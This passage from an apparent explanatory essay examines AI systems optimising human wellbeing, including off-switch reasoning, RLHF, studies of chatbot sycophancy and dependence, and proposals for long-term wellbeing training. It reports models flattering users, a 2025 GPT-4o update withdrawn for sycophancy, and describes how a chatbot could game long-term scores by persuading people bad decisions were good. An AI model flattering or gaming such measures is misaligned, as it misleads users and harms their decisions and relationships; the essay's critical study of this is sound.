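The weight on suffering, *λ* in the formula *W = P − λN*, matters only if the system can't avoid suffering without reducing happiness. If it could give people all the happiness they can have with no suffering, that would be the best option at any positive weight. If the contrast thesis were true, *λ* would determine how much suffering the system kept. Suppose, for illustration, that some suffering increases happiness, with *P* = 100 + 20√*N*.

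| Weight on suffering (*λ*) | Suffering in the best life (*N*) | Happiness (*P*) | Net wellbeing (*W*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 300 | 200 |
| 2 | 25 | 200 | 150 |
| 10 | 1 | 120 | 110 |

Doubling the weight on suffering cuts the amount of suffering to a quarter, but no fixed weight removes it, because in this formula the first bit of suffering always produces enough happiness to outweigh it. A high weight is also dangerous if the system can affect how many people exist, because using Smart's painless weapon might then score higher than letting people live.

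The time horizon determines which sacrifices the system will impose. If it counts only the next day's wellbeing, it has no reason to make a student revise or a patient have an operation. A very long horizon could justify enormous sacrifices now. Suppose a policy would lower everyone's wellbeing by 10 units this year and raise theirs or their successors' by 0.1 units in every later year, forever. With a yearly discount factor of 0.99, the discounted gains total 0.1 × 99 = 9.9 units, so the system rejects the policy. With a factor of 0.995, they total 19.9 and it accepts the policy, but few people could say which factor is right.

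Improvements in long-term wellbeing are also harder to check. Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2024) point out in *Positive AI* that wellbeing changes slowly while AI systems go through optimisation cycles quickly. A system could make thousands of adjustments before anyone learned whether the first one had improved people's lives.

### Leaving the objective open to correction

Since philosophers haven't settled on a theory of wellbeing, a designer might give the system several and have it maximise their average. Suppose wireheading scores 100 on hedonism, 20 on desire theory and 5 on an objective list, while an ordinary good life scores 60 on all three. The system would choose the ordinary life, which averages 60 to wireheading's 42 or so. But if wireheading scores 1,000 on hedonism, its average rises to about 342 and the system would choose it instead. Averaging protects people only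 if no theory can produce enormous scores, so the designer would have to limit each theory's scale or reject any option that scores terribly on a serious theory.

Uncertainty can also give a system a reason to accept correction. Suppose it assigns equal probability to a plan being worth +10 or −20. Going ahead is worth −5 on average. If it asks someone who can tell which case it is and will stop a bad plan, the expected value is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues developed this argument in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). A system that is certain of its objective gains nothing by asking. The benefit also shrinks if people often make mistakes, which they do when they predict what will make them happy.

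Marklund and colleagues suggest two safeguards: limiting how capable the optimiser is, and having it keep learning what people want. They prove that a weak enough optimiser can do better than no optimiser, even with very little information about people's preferences. However, they show only that a suitable proxy and level of optimisation exist, not how to find them. Limiting the optimiser also means giving up some of the good it could do.

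Leaving the objective open can do harm, because people may change a good objective to a worse one, and millions may suffer while they argue. But a mistake that people can still fix is usually much less serious than one they can't. Many of the extreme outcomes above would also change the people who are supposed to correct the system. Someone who has been wireheaded will probably not ask to be disconnected, and someone with very low standards will say she is satisfied. Their approval afterwards would be weak evidence that the system had chosen well, so people need to be able to object before it acts.

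## What AI systems trained on immediate satisfaction do to later wellbeing

An AI system that maximises wellbeing across a whole society is still hypothetical, but hundreds of millions of people already use chatbots whose training rewards answers that people like when they read them. This training can do harm because pleasing answers don't reliably leave people better off.

### How a chatbot learns what people like

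Developers use people's preferences to shape a chatbot in four main steps.

1. They take a model that has learned to predict text and have it write two answers to the same message.
2. A person reads both answers and picks the better one. Many people do this for many messages.
3. Engineers train a reward model to give higher scores to the answers people picked.
4. They adjust the chatbot so that it writes answers with higher scores, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

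The standard reward model assumes that the chance of someone preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

*P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))*

Suppose a man tells a chatbot about an argument with his brother and asks if he was right. The chatbot could tell him he was (answer A) or ask how his brother would tell the story (answer B). If 70% of raters prefer A, the reward model will learn to score it about 0.85 higher than B, because 1 / (1 + exp(−0.85)) is about 0.70. The chatbot will then give more answers like A.

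Nothing that happens after the rating enters this calculation, so A keeps its higher score even if the brothers don't speak for a year. A thoughtful rater might foresee this and pick B, so the method can account for consequences, but only as far as raters predict them correctly.

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, accept that this kind of training works well when people can judge an answer immediately, for example by running a piece of code. They think it fails for advice about relationships and hard decisions, where the answer someone wants to hear is often not the one that will help them. Companies that earn more from heavier use of a product have little reason to correct this.

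### Flattery

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users so much. In a post titled *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Users who tried the update before release seemed to like it, though some expert testers felt it was slightly off. OpenAI had made several changes at once, so the episode doesn't prove that the ratings were to blame.

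Sycophancy is unjustified agreement with users or approval of what they do. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested for it in eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers. On general requests for advice, human replies that took a clear side endorsed the asker's actions 39% of the time. The models' endorsement rate was higher by 48% on the researchers' measure. However, the typical model took a clear side on only 885 of the 3,027 questions.

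The models also sided with the writer in 51% of 2,000 Reddit posts where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. Since the researchers chose only posts with that verdict, every disagreement with the readers counted as flattery. To know whether the models are sometimes too harsh, we would also need posts where readers had backed the writer. All eleven models date from August 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may flatter more or less.

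Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. Two of the three had already appeared in a preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025). In two experiments, people imagined being in a dispute and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their actions. In the third, they discussed a real conflict of their own for eight rounds with GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to treat the person's actions as either justified or unjustified. The table shows how much higher or lower people scored after approval than after disapproval, on scales from 1 to 7.

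| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, with a reply supposedly from a person or an AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real dispute, live conversation | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

People rated the approving replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the live conversations, they were 13% more likely to say they would use the model again for similar questions. Believing that a reply came from an AI made people trust it less, but the reply influenced them just as much.

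The experiments didn't include a neutral reply, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from approval and how much from criticism. No one established who was at fault in the real disputes, either. If the man was right about his brother, he may have no reason to apologise. The "dependence" in the paper's title is only an intention to return, which people reported straight after one conversation.

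There is therefore good evidence that flattery changes how people judge a conflict, and that people like being flattered. Cheng and colleagues did not measure whether anyone later lost a friend or became less happy, but this is a reasonable worry. A chatbot that talks the man out of his guilt may make him feel better that evening while damaging his relationship with his brother.

### Following a chatbot's advice

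The best evidence about later wellbeing comes from a British trial reported in *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve* (2025). Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues randomly assigned 2,302 adults to different 20-minute conversations with GPT-4o. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. About 95% of participants answered follow-up questions two to three weeks later.

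By then, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group. Even among people with the most severe problems, 62% said they had. However, *Tailored to you* (2026) describes an experiment in which people were less likely to adopt moral advice when the AI justified it badly, so they don't seem to accept just any advice.

The researchers combined ten questionnaires, on subjects such as mood, sleep and anxiety, into one wellbeing score. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower than the control group, relative to where each had started. Two to three weeks later, both groups had returned to roughly their original level, and the difference between them was only 0.02, which could easily have been chance. If one unit is about one standard deviation, as is usual for such scores,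 both differences are small.

Some participants talked to a version of the chatbot that had personal details, such as their age and answers to earlier questions. They followed its advice slightly more often than people whose chatbot didn't have them (77.7% against 73.6%), and their wellbeing was 0.05 higher at the follow-up. But they did no better than people who had talked about hobbies.

The study's title slightly overstates this result. The hobby conversations also contained advice, which most people followed, and every group used a chatbot. The benefits of a single conversation about a career may also take longer than three weeks to appear. And since everyone used the same model, the trial can't show that training on preferences is why the advice didn't help more.

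The study didn't find much harm either. Between 6% and 8% of people in each group got worse on screening questions for depression or anxiety, with no clear difference between the groups. The researchers had added a filter that blocked harmful advice, but without it only 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen a potentially harmful message.

### A month of daily conversations

For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics.

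On average, people became very slightly less lonely over the month but spent slightly less time with other people. The study had no group that avoided chatbots, so the researchers couldn't rule out other causes, such as the season. Participants who used either voice ended up 0.03 to 0.04 points less lonely than those who typed, on a scale from 1 to 4, after the researchers adjusted for time spent chatting. That adjustment is a weakness because the voices themselves led people to chat for longer.

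People who spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier at the end of the month, saw other people less and were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot. The regression estimates for time were 0.03 for loneliness, −0.05 for socialising and 0.10 for dependence, on scales that went up to 4 or 5. The researchers accounted for how lonely people were at the start, but they did not set how long people talked. Someone whose partner left in the second week might chat more and become lonelier without the chatbot causing the loneliness.

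A companion study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), also found signs of emotional dependence among the heaviest users, roughly the top tenth. Most people in its sample used ChatGPT for practical or emotionally neutral purposes. Any serious harm may therefore affect a small group and not show up in an average.

Chatbots can also give good advice. *When AI Gives Advice* (2025) reports two studies, with 210 people in total, in which experts compared chatbots' advice with the most popular answers on Reddit. They ranked the chatbots' advice higher overall and for effectiveness and warmth, but did not assess what happened to anyone who followed it.

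### What social media suggest

Social media companies have been optimising for immediate reactions for longer. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Smitha Milli and colleagues (2025) asked roughly 800 Twitter users to rate posts. Twitter's algorithm had chosen some of the posts because it predicted that users would click, like or reply. The others were the latest posts from accounts the users followed.

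Of the political posts the algorithm chose, 62% expressed anger, compared with 52% of the latest political posts. Users said the algorithm's political posts made them feel worse about their opponents, and they did not prefer these posts to the latest ones. When the researchers ranked posts by what users said they wanted to see, users saw less anger, but perhaps also fewer posts from people who disagreed with them. What people click on is therefore an unreliable guide to what they want when they stop to think, and their considered preferences may not be a perfect guide to wellbeing either.

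Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) add in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* that platforms later tried to optimise for "long-term value", but mostly measured it by whether users stayed. A person can keep using an app for years without being better off for it.

### Two proposals from 2026

Denton and colleagues, who mostly work at Google, use the term "alignment myopia" for training that relies on immediate preferences and gives too little weight to later consequences. They want developers to consider how repeated use affects people's thinking, relationships, emotions and sense of identity, and they compare the immediate benefits with possible later harms in each area. For example, practising a difficult conversation with a chatbot may give someone the confidence to have it with a friend, but relying on the chatbot for every conflict may weaken their ability to handle conflict.

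Denton and colleagues cite evidence for some of the harms they describe. In a year-long study, cancer specialists became more productive with AI but gradually lost some of their expertise. Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues found that flattering AI makes human company feel more effortful and less satisfying over time. Other harms are conjectural, such as communities grieving together less after a disaster if people turn to chatbots for comfort. Denton and colleagues also say that current training methods are not the only cause of the problems they discuss.

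Anderson and colleagues propose that every major provider offer at least one optional mode trained and tested for long-term wellbeing. A user could ask the chatbot to be a "concierge" that carries out requests, a "collaborator" that thinks a problem through with them, or a "coach" that challenges them. The provider would judge the wellbeing mode partly by asking willing users, days or weeks later, whether they regretted a decision or had made progress towards a goal. It could also use existing questionnaires on life satisfaction and flourishing.

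In one example, someone keeps asking a chatbot about a romantic interest who sends mixed signals, and each time the chatbot says the other person is probably just busy. No single answer is clearly wrong, so people rating one answer at a time would have no reason to object. But after several weeks of reassurance, the user may have put off facing the truth and may wish they had seen it sooner.

### Deciding which answer deserves the credit

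Later outcomes are hard to use for training because they are rare and have many causes. If a woman is glad six weeks later that she changed jobs, her chatbot may have helped, but so may her sister or her new boss. Even if the chatbot did help, the developer has to work out which of its 40 replies made the difference.

Anderson and colleagues suggest three ways to deal with this. The easiest is to reward features of a reply that psychologists associate with wellbeing, such as encouraging someone to consider another person's point of view. The hardest is to follow up with people and compare entire conversations by their outcomes. The third falls between these in difficulty: a program predicts the outcome from part of a conversation, and the developer rewards each reply according to how it changes the prediction.

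Suppose the program estimates a 0.5 chance that the woman will be happy with her decision. The estimate falls to 0.4 after an evasive reply, then rises to 0.7 after a blunt one. Six weeks later she says she is happy with it, which counts as 1. The credits are −0.1, +0.3 and +0.3, which add up to 0.5, the final outcome minus the first estimate. The estimates in between cancel out, so the chatbot can't increase its total with replies that raise the estimate without improving the outcome. But this protection depends on knowing the real outcome. If the woman never answers and the developer uses the last estimate instead, the chatbot can increase its total just by raising that estimate.

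A developer can avoid part of the problem by comparing whole versions of a chatbot instead of individual replies. If it assigns users to versions at random, other influences on their wellbeing, such as family and work, should affect both groups equally. The effects are probably small, so the test would need many users. An 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations requires about 6,300 people per version (15.7 ÷ 0.05²). That is more than the British trial had in total, but not many for a company with hundreds of millions of users. Getting people to respond is the harder problem, and those who do may be unusually pleased or angry.

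Following up with people also raises privacy concerns. Anderson and colleagues reply that the surveys should be voluntary and collect as little information as possible. They add that developers already optimise for measures such as engagement, and that this also affects people's lives but receives much less scrutiny.

### Gaming a long-term score

A chatbot could also learn to improve its long-term scores without improving anyone's life. It might reduce regret by persuading people that a bad decision was a good one, or raise reported progress by steering them towards easy goals. Someone who gives up on becoming a doctor and decides to tidy a cupboard instead will probably report more progress. Wireheading, which uses electrodes to stimulate the brain's reward system, is an extreme version of the same problem, but a chatbot could lower someone's ambitions through conversation alone.

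Using several measures would make this harder. For instance, a developer could ask users about regret and also check whether they had dropped their original goals. Anderson and colleagues recommend setting firm limits on manipulation and unjustified agreement, and repeating the same tests after every major update. These checks won't catch every trick, but a developer can learn something from even an imperfect question about regret that they can't learn from an instant rating.

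### Comfort and paternalism

Some people will object that a chatbot shouldn't decide what is good for them. If a grieving woman wants comfort, giving her a lesson in resilience instead would be presumptuous. Denton and colleagues acknowledge this problem and note that people and cultures disagree about what wellbeing is. Anderson and colleagues reply that users should choose the mode themselves, see a short explanation whenever the chatbot disagrees with them, and be free to overrule it. They admit that some paternalism would remain, because a company's labels for the modes can influence which one people choose.

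Comforting someone is different from agreeing with them, and part of the objection depends on confusing the two. A chatbot can tell the man that quarrelling with a brother is miserable without telling him that he was right. Refusing to endorse a claim it has no grounds for isn't paternalistic, and a decent friend would do the same. It would be paternalistic to withhold comfort because sadness might be good for him. The argument that sadness is useful doesn't justify that, since the man can have a reason to ring his brother without feeling worse.

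The case is harder when someone's wishes conflict. A man may choose the coach on Monday because he knows he seeks too much reassurance, then try to switch it off on Thursday night because he wants some. Letting him do so removes the coach when he needs it most, but refusing puts his earlier wish above his current one. Anderson and colleagues would let him switch. That seems right for an adult with an ordinary problem, especially if the chatbot first reminds him why he chose the coach. But it also limits how much good the mode can do, and people who most want flattery may never turn it on.

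### What developers say they measure

Denton and colleagues say that evidence about long-term effects rarely influences how developers train and test their models. But developers have published some relevant measures. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* that it cared less about time spent than about whether people had done what they came to do. In October 2025, it said it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models. In December 2025, Anthropic described its tests for sycophancy in a post on users' wellbeing.

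Tests like these can catch a flattering model before its release, which OpenAI failed to do that April. But they examine only what a chatbot writes, so they can't show how its users are doing a month later. OpenAI also said in its August post that it pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. Return visits may be such a sign, but flattery also made people more inclined to return in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues.
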